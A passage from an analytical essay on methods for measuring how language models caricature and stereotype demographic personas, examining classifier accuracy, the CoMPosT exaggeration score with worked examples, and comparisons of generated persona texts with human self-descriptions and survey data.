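| Repeated label | "As a nonbinary guitarist" | Remove the label, then test again |
| Style | A 20-year-old opens with "hey everyone" | Train a classifier on function words and punctuation only |
| Length | One persona's comments run longer | Train a classifier on word counts only |
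| Real difference of opinion | A conservative opposes a tax | Compare with survey answers |
| Stereotype | A nonbinary driver discusses only gender-neutral car design | Read the texts that the classifier is surest about |

A stated label can by itself produce a high score. If the label appears in a share *r* of the persona's texts and in none of the default ones, a classifier that checks only for the label has an accuracy of (1 + *r*) / 2. That is 0.65 if the label appears in 30% of the persona's texts and 0.95 if it appears in 90%. *CoMPosT* prints four comments that GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person, on guitar music and cars, and all four contain the word "nonbinary". None of the printed comments by "a man" mentions being a man. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two personas.

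*CoMPosT* leaves labels in the texts, so a researcher who wants to test whether they alone explain the score has to delete them before computing the embeddings and then train a new forest. If the score drops to 0.5, the label was the only difference, and if it barely changes, something else separates the texts. Lutz and colleagues replaced labels with a placeholder, which is reasonable when comparing labelled groups with one another. But texts by "a person" have few labels to replace, so in a comparison with them the placeholder would become a new label. Even deleting the label from a phrase like "As a guitarist" leaves "As a" behind, so a stricter test would remove the whole sentence.

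Other clues will remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added details such as languages and hobbies to résumés without names, then asked models to infer each applicant's ethnicity and gender. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13 on ethnicity without the details and 0.97 with all of them, and nearly all of the improvement came from the languages. On gender, activities, volunteering and hobbies raised the score from 0.47 to 0.98. The experiment shows that a few such details are enough for a model to infer ethnicity or gender, but not how often models add them to personas, because the researchers planted them.

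In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network whose members used several different models. From vocabulary alone, they could identify which model had written a text with 92% accuracy, but which persona with only 33%, where chance was 2.3%. They based the personas on AI agents' accounts instead of demographic groups. Still, generating the persona's texts with one model and the default texts with another risks measuring the difference between the models.

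### Should a classifier be able to tell groups apart?

Lutz and colleagues object to generated self-descriptions that differ by race or gender alone. They see little evidence that real people's self-descriptions differ so neatly, especially among marginalised groups. Race and gender are only part of how people see themselves, so on this view a model that produces such texts reduces people to two traits. Cheng and colleagues are less strict in *CoMPosT*. They want simulations to preserve relevant differences between people, and object only when a persona's typical features dominate the text.

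The stricter view is more convincing for some questions than for others. Many of the texts in *Marked Personas* describe a face in a mirror, and hair and skin colour vary with race, so a classifier could separate many such descriptions even if they were truthful. The view is more convincing for an open question such as "How would you describe yourself?", which people can answer by talking about their jobs or children. It is most convincing for a comment on guitar chords, where race and gender rarely matter.

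The prompt complicates this, because telling a model that it is a Hispanic woman and then asking it to describe itself implies that the label matters. A real Hispanic woman given the same instruction might mention the label too. "Little evidence" of a difference is also weaker than evidence that there is no difference.

The disagreement mostly disappears for opinions. Lutz and colleagues expect survey answers to differ between groups, and a simulated conservative who was indistinguishable from "a person" on gun laws would be a failure. So neither 0.5 nor 1 is the right target accuracy for every task. A better target is the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on texts by real people. If it could tell real women's comments about guitar music from other people's with an accuracy of 0.55, an accuracy of 0.65 for simulated women would be too high. Even equal scores could hide a problem, because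 the classifier might identify real women by the songs they play and simulated women by how often they mention being women.

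## Scoring how far a persona is exaggerated

A classifier can show that the comments GPT-4 writes as a nonbinary guitarist differ from those it writes as "a person", but not whether talk of identity has displaced talk of the guitar. *CoMPosT* measures this by placing the persona's texts on a scale. Texts on the same topic by "a person" define 0, and texts by the same persona on no particular topic define 1. A score near 1 means that GPT-4 wrote much as it would have if the prompt hadn't mentioned a guitar.

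### Building the scale

The texts come from variations on a single prompt.

| Start of the prompt | With a topic | Without a topic |
|---|---|---|
| "A nonbinary person posted" | The persona's texts, which need a score | Default-topic texts, which define 1 |
| "A person posted" | Default-persona texts, which define 0 | Not used as an end point |

The researcher first finds the seed words, which separate the two end points, using the log-odds method and the 1.96 cut-off described earlier. For a nonbinary person and the topic "how to dress for a funeral", the seed words typical of the persona include "gender", "identity" and "society", and those typical of the topic include "family", "deceased" and "dark".

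Each seed word then needs an embedding. The researcher embeds every sentence that contains the word in either set of end-point texts, and averages the results. Averaging the embeddings of all the persona's seed words gives one end of the axis, and averaging those of the topic's seed words gives the other. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona-topic axis:

*V* = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k* − (*t*₁ + … + *t*ₘ) / *m*

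Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the embeddings of the *k* persona words, and *t*₁ to *t*ₘ are those of the *m* topic words. The vector *V* points from the topic towards the persona.

The last step is to calculate the cosine similarity between *V* and the embedding of each complete text, and to average the similarities within each set of 100 texts. If the average is *s* for the persona's texts, *s*₀ for the default-persona texts and *s*₁ for the default-topic texts, then

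exaggeration score = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

The toy example from the first section gave each comment two numbers, the first for talk of guitar playing and the second for talk of gender. Comment A, about chord charts, was (5, 0); comment B, by a nonbinary guitarist who plays beyond gender norms, was (3, 4); and comment C, by a nonbinary person who hopes for a more accepting world, was (0, 2). A can serve as the default-persona text, C as the default-topic text and B as the text to score. If the topic's seed words average (4, 0) and the persona's average (1, 3), subtracting the topic's average from the persona's gives the axis (1 − 4, 3 − 0) = (−3, 3), which has a length of about 4.24.

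| Text | Sum of products with the axis | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × −3 + 0 × 3 = −15 | −0.71 | 0 |
| B | 3 × −3 + 4 × 3 = 3 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 × −3 + 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.71 | 1 |

Comment B is 60% of the way from a comment about guitars to a comment about being nonbinary.

### How far apart the end points are

The same score can be solid or almost meaningless, depending on the distance between the end points. Both rows below give 0.60.

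| Default persona | Default topic | Persona | Score | Score if the persona's similarity rises by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the end points are 0.50 apart, so a rise of 0.02 adds 0.04 to the score. In the second row, they are only 0.05 apart, so the same rise moves the persona's texts from just past the middle of the scale to the end.

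A rise of that size could easily be due to chance. If the similarities of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 texts has a standard error of 0.01. That is 0.02 points of the score in the first row and 0.2 in the second. The end points are also averages of samples, which adds further error. A study that averages scores over many topics should report how far apart the end points were for each topic, because a few topics with narrow gaps could distort the average.

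The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1, although Cheng and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1. With the end points in the first row, a persona whose texts average 0.35 would score 1.10, and one whose texts average −0.25 would score −0.10. A negative score would mean that the persona kept to the topic more closely than "a person" did. A score above 1 would mean that the persona talked about its identity even more than when it was given no topic, which could happen if the topic were gender or race.

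### Where the axis comes from

The axis is adapted from a method in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) for measuring where descriptions of people fall between opposites such as beautiful and ugly. They took groups of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and used the language model BERT to compute embeddings of these adjectives in Wikipedia sentences.

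Opposites are hard to separate this way because they occur in similar sentences, such as "the soup was hot" and "the soup was cold". To get round this, Lucy and colleagues hid the adjective in up to 1,000 sentences and had BERT estimate how well its synonyms and antonyms would fit the gap. They discarded sentences that suited the antonyms better and kept the 100 that suited the synonyms best.

They then tested each axis by leaving out one adjective at a time, rebuilding the axis from the rest, and checking whether the omitted adjective still fell on its own side. With their best method, 512 of their 723 axes passed. The worst axes included the one for east and west. Their BERT axes also separated lower-class from upper-class poorly, which is a reason for caution when measuring social groups this way.

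Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check by removing a seed word and comparing its embedding with the two ends of the axis. In all of their axes, the word was closer to the end it came from. But their check was much easier to pass. A persona's seed words by definition occur mostly in the default-topic texts, and each word's embedding is an average over the sentences it occurs in. Two persona words will therefore have similar embeddings whenever the default-topic texts resemble one another. If "gender" and "identity" always appeared in the same sentences, their embeddings would be identical, and removing one would not test the axis.

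Passing this check shows that the end points differ in content, which a reader could see from the seed words. The researchers also read the lists and could easily tell which end was which. Neither check shows that texts halfway along the axis seem half as caricatured to a reader. A direct test could ask people to rank texts by how much identity dominates them, then compare their ranking with the scores. Lucy and colleagues did something similar for occupations, asking three students to rank the output of several methods by how well it suited each type of job.

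### Which personas scored highest

Cheng and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 forum comments and interview answers that they had tested with the classifier. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. In the interviews, the nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle-Eastern personas did. Men and women had the lowest scores. The researchers were surprised that the Asian and woman personas scored fairly low, and suggest that language models may treat them as defaults to some extent.

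The scores have no threshold above which a text is a caricature. An average of 0.23 counted as highly exaggerated, although it is much closer to the default person than to the other end of the scale. The results are therefore better evidence for ranking personas by how much GPT-4 exaggerated them than for counting how many it caricatured.

In a small test with simulated tweets, Republican users scored higher on average than Democratic users, but Democratic users scored relatively high when tweeting about race. Topics such as "labor unions" and "transgender people" produced higher scores than named public figures. Among those figures, Anthony Fauci produced the lowest score. The paper calls him the only non-politician, but the list also includes the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas.

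### General and specific topics

The forum topics came in pairs of one general and one specific topic, such as "cars and vehicles" and a guide to overcoming a fear of driving. The general topic usually produced more exaggeration, and everyday topics produced more than controversial ones. Health had the highest average score, followed by philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business.

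Cheng and colleagues wrote topics about health at five levels of detail. The first was simply "health" and the second was "mental health". The third included "social media's effect on mental health", and the fourth was the question "Is social media bad for your mental health?" The fifth consisted of full questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as one about the best thing a person had done for their mental health in a very dark period. Scores fell as the topics became more specific. Longer topics did not otherwise have lower scores, so length alone is unlikely to be the reason.

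Part of this result follows from how the scale works. A prompt for a comment "on health" is barely more specific than a prompt for a comment on anything, and comments on anything score 1 by definition. As a topic becomes vaguer, the persona's prompt becomes more like the default-topic prompt, so the score should rise even if the model's associations with the group stay the same. A persona such as "a left-handed person" could serve as a control. If it also scored higher on "health" than on a detailed question, the effect would have little to do with stereotypes.

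The health experiment also has two smaller weaknesses. The researchers chose health because it had the highest score, so some of the initial drop could be regression to the mean. The more detailed topics were all about mental health, so the subject changed along with the level of detail. Neither problem explains why scores kept falling at the later levels.

The researchers' practical advice from this, to give simulated people specific topics, is still sound. Someone who wants to know what a Black voter thinks of a bus fare will get a more relevant answer by asking about the fare than by asking about transport. But the model's assumptions about the group remain, and a specific question only leaves less room for them to appear in the answer.

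The interview answers scored about as low as the specific forum topics, so the researchers tested whether the setting was responsible by putting the forum topics to interviewees and the interview questions to forum users. Scores still varied by topic in the same way. They were slightly higher overall after the swap, and the researchers wonder whether GPT-4 had memorised some topics in their usual settings, but they didn't test this.

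Some of the interview questions invite people to talk about themselves. Two of the highest-scoring questions asked about the respondent's social class and how important it is to live somewhere with a strong sense of community. Hispanic people who responded by describing their family and heritage would be answering the question, but their answers would score closer to the persona end of the scale.

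### A different yardstick for each persona

The exaggeration score places a norm at 0 and the model's own portrayal of the group at 1, but it has no point for the true measurement in Perkins's definition. If comments by real nonbinary guitarists would average 0.1, a model that scores 0.6 exaggerates. Without knowing where real comments fall, a researcher can't tell whether a low score is too high or a moderate one is about right.

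*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, avoids this problem by comparing the differences between simulated countries with those between real ones. A score below 100% means the simulation flattens the real differences, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them. This works for multiple-choice answers, for which real surveys exist. Cheng and colleagues designed their score for open-ended text, where comparable human writing is harder to find.

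Because the model's portrayal is the standard of comparison, the standard also changes from persona to persona. The table gives some of the seed words that Cheng and colleagues list.

| Persona | Seed words |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary person | gender, nonbinary, identity, binary |
| Black person | black, race, racism, conversations |
| Hispanic person | hispanic, heritage, proud, traditions |
| Conservative person | government, values, traditional, limited |
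| Moderate person | opinions, perspectives, common, ground |
| 80-year-old person | technology, learn, online, changes |
| 20-year-old person | forum, hey, everyone, discussions |
| Man | laptop, battery, performance, purchased |
| Woman | vacuum, cleaner, suction, skin |

A high score means that the text dwells on gender when the persona is a nonbinary person, but that it resembles a laptop review when the persona is a man. GPT-4 is unlikely to discuss battery life when it writes as a man about how to tell if you love someone, so the text will score low even if its remarks on love are stereotyped. The same persona might score high on a topic such as computers, where laptops are relevant.

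Laptops came to define men because of how the end points were chosen. The prompts for the default-persona and default-topic texts differ both in whether they name a group and in whether they give a topic, so some seed words mark the absence of a topic more than the presence of a group. "Forum", "hey" and "discussions" are typical of people of any age introducing themselves to a forum, and GPT-4 might well also review laptops if the prompt said "a person" and gave no topic.

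The fourth cell in the table of prompts could separate the two. If a researcher chose the persona's words by comparing "A man posted the following comment to an online forum" with the same prompt for "a person", neither set would have a topic, so any laptop reviews common to both would drop out. This might leave hardly any seed words for men, which would show that GPT-4 had no distinctive picture of a man to exaggerate. For now, the low scores for men and women don't prove that GPT-4 portrays them more fairly than it does nonbinary people.

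Differences in the seed words don't explain every difference in score. The seed words for the Asian persona include "asian", "cultures" and "stereotypes", so they concern identity as much as those for the Hispanic persona do, yet the Asian persona scored lower. This contrast is better evidence of a real difference in how much identity dominated the text GPT-4 generated for each persona.

### Stereotypes that score low

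The vacuum-cleaner review described earlier helps define a score of 1 on the scale for women. When GPT-4 was given a topic, the woman persona's comments contained other stereotypes, but they scored low because they didn't resemble that review.

A stereotype can even lower a score by matching the topic. The seed words for the topic "holidays and traditions" include "family", "together" and "love". If GPT-4 made every woman write about bringing her family together while every man wrote about football, the women would look more faithful to the topic. Counting marked words in the comments by men and women would reveal the difference.

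### Labels and irrelevant text

Words such as "nonbinary", "black", "asian" and "hispanic" are seed words, so a text that merely repeats the label from its prompt will tend to score closer to the persona end of the axis. Suppose a comment begins "As a Black guitarist" and then explains tablature clearly for five sentences. The comment exaggerates nothing, but it will probably score higher than the same comment without the opening. As with the classifier, a researcher can delete the labels from the texts and the seed words, rebuild the axis and see how far the scores fall.

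Labels can also be ambiguous. The seed words for the topic of dressing for a funeral include "black" and "conservative", because people wear black and dress conservatively. If a researcher scored a Black persona on that topic, the embedding for "black" would average sentences about race with sentences about clothes.

Text about neither the group nor the topic can also score as highly exaggerated. If the toy example had a third number for talk of the weather, a comment only about the weather could be (0, 0, 5). Its cosine similarity with the axis would be 0, halfway between the end points of −0.71 and 0.71, so it would score 0.5. With end points of −0.20 and 0.30, it would score 0.4. Both scores are well above the 0.23 that counted as highly exaggerated in 2023, although the comment has nothing to do with anybody's identity. A refusal to write the comment could score similarly, which is another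 reason to remove refusals before scoring.

Like a classifier's accuracy, an average score can hide a few gross caricatures among many ordinary texts. The method gives a similarity for every text, so a study can easily publish the whole distribution.

### When the topic concerns the group

The persona and the topic are at opposite ends of the axis, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. That makes sense for a nonbinary person and guitar music, but less so for a Republican tweeting about the Republican Party or a Black person discussing the removal of Confederate statues. Someone who mentions race in a comment about those statues may be staying on topic.

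Words that are common at both end points don't become seed words, so overlap of this kind makes the axis depend on the remaining differences, which may be incidental. It also moves the end points closer together, which makes the score more sensitive to chance. Cheng and colleagues note that subtracting one end from the other adjusts the scale to how closely the persona and the topic are related. Dividing by the gap puts all the scores in the same units, but scores based on a narrow gap are still more sensitive to chance.

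This may help explain why the conservative and liberal personas had the widest gaps between everyday and controversial topics. "Government" and "limited" are typical of GPT-4's conservatives, and they stand out in a comment about skincare more than in one about the minimum wage, where the "a person" persona might use them too. The conservative persona's comments could focus equally on government for both topics and still score lower on the minimum wage.

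### Survivors, officials and later models

The overlap is especially important in the main later study to use the score. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had models write two accounts of each of 197 historical events from January 2000 to February 2025, one as someone directly affected and one as someone indirectly affected. For a mine collapse in Afghanistan, the models wrote as a survivor and as a government official. The researchers chose roles instead of races or genders partly to avoid reinforcing essentialism.

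| Model | Directly affected | Indirectly affected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.488 | 0.404 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.497 | 0.391 | 0.106 |

For GPT-4o, the difference is about 6.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it varied between events with a standard deviation of 0.159, more than twice its average. If it followed a bell curve, the directly affected persona would have scored higher in about 68% of events, so Lamia and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that directly affected personas "consistently" show more exaggeration. Each persona also wrote only one account of each event, so the score for any particular event is much less reliable than an average of 100 texts.

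The larger doubt is whether the difference reflects exaggeration, because a persona's name can mention the event. The persona in the mining example is "Survivor of the Mine Collapse", so even the prompt that leaves out the event refers to it. A model speaking as this survivor will talk about the collapse either way, and words about being trapped underground may become typical of the persona. Using those words to describe the event then looks like exaggeration. "Afghan Government Official" doesn't name an event, so the official's account is less affected.

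The default prompt adds to the difficulty because it asks the model to "Describe the following event", while the other prompts ask it to speak as someone. In the printed example, the survivor recalls losing friends and escaping through a tunnel, and the official discusses unregulated mining. First-person memories differ from a neutral description, but a survivor ought to provide them. Lamia and colleagues acknowledge that the score may confuse an expressive style with exaggeration. To separate the two, they could replace the survivor with "a miner", have the default persona speak in the first person, and see whether the gap remains.

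The rerun of *CoMPosT* in *Shachi* had an average error of 0.06 against the original scores, compared with 0.23 when the researchers shuffled the model's responses at random. This suggests that the procedure produces a similar spread of scores when other researchers run it, but because the scores were sorted, the result again doesn't confirm the ranking of personas. The framework's formal tests of statistical equivalence covered only three other tasks.

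No study appears to have published exaggeration scores for a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would still answer a question about guitar music with a statement about gender. Recent work has moved towards measuring how exaggerated personas interact. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from an American election survey and placed them on a simulated Twitter, using models that included GPT-5.4-mini. Personas given full political descriptions formed almost completely separate networks for each party.

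The researchers then deleted statements about which party and candidate each persona supported and which political groups it loved or hated. The personas kept their general ideology and the issues they cared about, but ties between the parties rose almost to the levels found in real Twitter networks. Adding hobbies and other non-political preferences to the full descriptions did not reduce the polarisation. This suggests that giving a persona more interests may not stop an explicit label from dominating its behaviour, although the result concerns networks rather than the wording of individual texts.

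## Comparing generated personas with what people write

Judging whether a generated persona exaggerates requires comparing it with human writing. Researchers have collected both self-descriptions by members of a group and descriptions by outsiders pretending to be members. A model that mentions heritage far more often than members do is exaggerating. If its texts resemble the outsiders' imitations, it has probably learned the stereotype.

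Self-descriptions are an imperfect measure because people leave out what they take for granted and write different things depending on who is asking. A Black woman who never mentions her hair, for example, may still wear braids. The fairest comparison would give people and models the same task, but that is hard to do.

### Describing oneself and pretending to be someone else

For *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White crowdworkers in the United States to answer prompts as themselves, and then as someone of the other race and the same gender. When they trained classifiers to tell the real identities from the portrayed ones, known stereotypes were among the features that best distinguished the two. Stereotypes and generalisations were more common among the White participants. According to Cheng and colleagues,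 who later reused the data, White people imagining themselves as Black used them most.

The two kinds of text came from different prompts as well as different writers. The self-descriptions answered the prompt "Describe yourself", while the imitations answered a prompt that began "Imagine you are" and named a race. The second prompt signals that race matters and includes no other facts. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the writer by also asking Black participants to imagine that they are Black. These participants might mention race more than they did when describing themselves.

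A language model writing as a persona is in the same position as a person pretending to belong to a group, because it has the group's label but no experience of its own to describe. Outsiders' imitations are therefore the fairer comparison, but only members' own writing can show whether a portrayal is exaggerated.

### Counting listed stereotypes

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues used these human texts as a baseline. They scored each text by the percentage of its words that appear on published lists of American stereotypes about Black and White people. One GPT-4 persona of a Black man includes the words "I stand at a tall 6'2" with a strong, athletic build". "Tall" and "athletic" are on the list for Black people, so this excerpt scores 18% (2 of 11 words).

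On average, the generated texts contained a higher percentage of listed words than the human ones. But the models used only the favourable words, while people used a wider range. The percentage doesn't show this difference because it counts "tall" and "lazy" the same way. For example, a 100-word human text with one listed insult scores 1%, while a 100-word generated text with "tall" and "athletic" scores 2%.

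GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list for Black people than its Black personas did. One begins by describing a White man as "generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair". As noted earlier, GPT-3.5 used "tall" and "athletic" for both races, so the scores do not show that it applies Black stereotypes mainly to White people.

A word stereotypes a group only if a writer uses it more for that group than for others. A better score would subtract the percentage for White personas from the percentage for Black ones, separately for models and people. On the list for Black people, that difference would be positive for GPT-4 and negative for GPT-3.5. Subtracting would also remove some of the effect of subject matter. A model that describes a persona's body has more chances to use a listed word, whatever the persona's race, than a person who responds to "Describe yourself"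 by writing about her job.

### Self-descriptions from 126 people

*A Tale of Two Identities* is the largest direct comparison here of self-descriptions with matching personas. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 141 people in the United States six questions each, such as "Please describe your average day." They removed 15 people whose answers a detector had flagged as probably AI-generated, which left 756 answers from 126 people: 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 White, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native, 21 Hispanic and 6 multiracial or other.

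GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as the participants. The researchers gave the models four levels of detail about each participant: race only; race and age; race, age and gender; and a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 participants, three models and four levels, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

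One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about being a single parent of five, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and being "often the only woman and person of color in the room". The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o's text seems to answer the question about defining traits, while hers seems to answer the request to describe herself. No model could have guessed from her profile that she had five children, but GPT-4o could have invented other ordinary details instead of writing about her race and gender.

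The word lists show the same tendency. The table gives some of the words the researchers found with the log-odds method, using White people or personas as the default.

| Group | Models, race only | Models, full profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, atlanta, strength, justice | hustle, grinding, music, resilience | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestors, land, traditions, earth | heritage, land, elders, respect | business, festival, native, morals |
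| Asian | parents, heritage, balancing, worlds | korean, firstgen, hr, physicians | math, anime, student, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, tamales | mexico, roots, abuela, vibrant | technical, science, god, design |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, bakery, clients, advisor | husband, southern, house, children |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that the models overemphasized race however much detail the prompt gave. This holds for the Hispanic and American Indian personas, whose word lists hardly changed. For Asian personas, some words about work replaced "heritage" and "balancing" when the prompt gave the full profile, but "asian" and "cultural" remained near the top.

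The list of words that real Asian participants used more than White participants did includes "math", "anime" and "games". A reader would probably have called these words stereotypes if a model had written them for Asian personas, but a word can fit a stereotype without exaggerating anything. However, the list comes from only 26 people, and one anime fan answering six questions could have put "anime" on it. Other words on the people's lists, such as "before", "large" and "number", seem to be there by chance.

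The models wrote 12 times as many answers as the people did, so their word lists are more reliable, and smaller differences can be statistically significant. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers could repeatedly draw a random sample of generated answers the same size as the human set and recalculate the word list each time.

### Length, style and instructions

The researchers asked participants for at least 500 words per answer, but asked the models for a paragraph of at least five or six sentences. One sentence about heritage takes up a sixth of a six-sentence answer but very little of a 500-word one. It is unclear how long the human answers were. Writing six 500-word answers in the 30 minutes allowed would require writing 100 words a minute, and the engineering manager's answer is 65 words long as printed.

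Style also explains part of the contrast. The researchers ranked words by TF-IDF and found that people of every race used words such as "like", "want" and "things". They interpret this as a less racialised way of describing oneself. But the same contrast appears for White participants and White personas, where "want", "good" and "try" ranked high for people and "community", "values" and "personal" ranked high for the models. That is a difference between casual and polished writing. Style doesn't explain why "heritage", "ancestors" and "abuela" appear only on the models' lists for minorities.

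The most serious difference is that the models' prompt said each answer "must reflect your persona strongly", while the participants received no similar instruction. A model given only someone's race can hardly follow that instruction without writing about race. But with the same instruction, the models wrote about hiking, honesty and the Midwest for White personas. The instruction may therefore have made all the personas more stereotyped, but it can't fully explain why some groups' personas focused on heritage and another's on hobbies.

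The participants had also just selected their race on a form, which might have brought it to mind, yet they still rarely made it their main topic. This strengthens the comparison. The effect of removing the 15 people with suspicious answers is less certain. It made the human baseline cleaner if the AI-text detector was right, but if the detector mistook formal, upbeat writing for AI text, the researchers removed the people who wrote most like the models and widened the gap between human and generated text.

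*The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins et al., 2025) compared ten generated personas with ten invented by experts in human-computer interaction, who wrote one each and had no deep experience of writing personas. Participants could tell the two sets apart. They found the generated personas clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. Twenty personas are too few for a general conclusion, but because the experts also made people up rather than describing themselves, the result suggests that having to invent someone doesn't fully explain why models stereotype.

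### Sentiment and creativity scores

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also scored how positive the answers were, using VADER's word list and RoBERTa, a neural network. The table leaves out the group of six multiracial and other participants.

| Group | Models, VADER | Models, RoBERTa | People, VADER | People, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Black | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
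| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| White | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Asian | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The models' descriptions were more positive than people's for every group. The researchers call this benevolent bias and stress that the gap was especially large for minorities such as Hispanic people. Measured with VADER, the gap was 0.20 for Hispanic people and 0.10 for White people. But the models' scores for these two groups differed by only 0.03, while people's scores differed by 0.07. With RoBERTa, the differences were similar, at 0.04 for the models and 0.11 for people. Most of the extra gap therefore comes from differences between what 21 Hispanic and 23 White participants wrote.

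The last set of measures treats each answer as a piece of creative writing and scores it using embeddings and word frequencies.

| Measure | What it compares | Models, race only | Models, full profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Neighbouring sentences in an answer | 1.165 | 1.267 | 1.276 |
| Diversity | Answers from the same group | 1.621 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
| Novelty | A group's diversity with that of all the answers | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.105 |
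| Complexity | Rarity and range of the words | 1.720 | 1.717 | 0.656 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude from the surprisal scores that generated narratives are slightly more formulaic. With a full profile, the scores differ by 0.009, or 0.7%. The difference is statistically significant, but a reader would hardly notice it.

Even the direction of that difference is doubtful. The overall human average is 1.276, but all five human groups in the breakdown by race average less, between 1.202 and 1.267. Weighted by the number of people, the five groups average 1.234. The six remaining participants would need to average about 2.1 to raise the total to 1.276, and unrelated sentences score about 2, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations. If 1.234 is closer to the correct average, the personas with full profiles were less predictable than the people. The personas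 based only on race still scored below people in all five groups.

The novelty formula only compares how varied two sets of answers are, yet the researchers interpret a high score as a sign that a group's themes differ from those of other groups. If Black personas all wrote about jazz and Asian personas all wrote about kimchi, with equal variety, their scores would be the same. Among the race-only personas, ranking the five groups by novelty exactly reverses their ranking by diversity, so novelty adds little. The complexity scores are inconsistent with the published formula, which can't exceed 1.

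The researchers call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", in which a model makes a minority persona's race highly visible while leaving the person hollow. Their word lists support the claim about visibility, although the prompt probably inflated how visible race was. The claim about hollowness depends more on the creativity scores. Among these, only the lower diversity, which concerns variation within a group, gives the claim much support.

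### Do models write like members or like outsiders?

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason to expect models to sound like outsiders to the groups they portray. Text on the web seldom states its author's race or disability, and when a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model that learns what tends to follow the words "blind person" may therefore learn mostly what sighted people write about blind people.

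To test this, they recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as Black women. For each identity, they compared 100 answers from each of four models, including the mid-2023 version of GPT-4, with answers from members and from outsiders speaking about or as members. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, found the member answer and the outsider answer closest to each model answer, and tested which of the two was closer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, some based on shared words and some on answers sorted into categories.

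The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders. The one question about life as a member of the group gives 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models), and the two questions on topics such as immigration give 48.

| Persona | Life in the group | Topics such as immigration |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
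| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

On the second type of question, the generated answers were also closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. Wang and colleagues found no such effect on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, because the answers hardly varied with identity.

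In one example of the problem, GPT-4 wrote about immigration as someone with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well think of this, but a blind person has little reason to bring up eyesight when asked about border policy.

White personas had the highest count, even though White is the usual default. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely comment on their own race, so other people write much of the text that names it. If so, sounding like an outsider is a different problem from othering and can also affect the default group.

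The six measures reuse the same answers, so 23 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. A model could also be closer to outsiders and still be far from both groups. And outsiders and models both have to build an answer from a label, so some of the resemblance may come from role-play itself, as when both begin by announcing who they are.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing labels with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the generated answers for Black men and women closer to those of group members, but did not make them match. As in the study by Lutz and colleagues, the names may have helped partly by hiding the group. A model that ignored the name and gave an ordinary answer might also move closer to group members' answers.

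### Dividing the simulated gap by the real one

Opinions are easier to check than self-descriptions, because a survey supplies a number for each group. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, while a model's simulated groups agree at 90% and 10%. The real gap is 10 points and the simulated gap is 80, so the model has made it eight times too large. In general,

gap ratio = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

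where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the model's figures for the two groups and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model preserves the difference, a ratio between 0 and 1 means that it shrinks the difference, and a negative ratio means that it reverses it.

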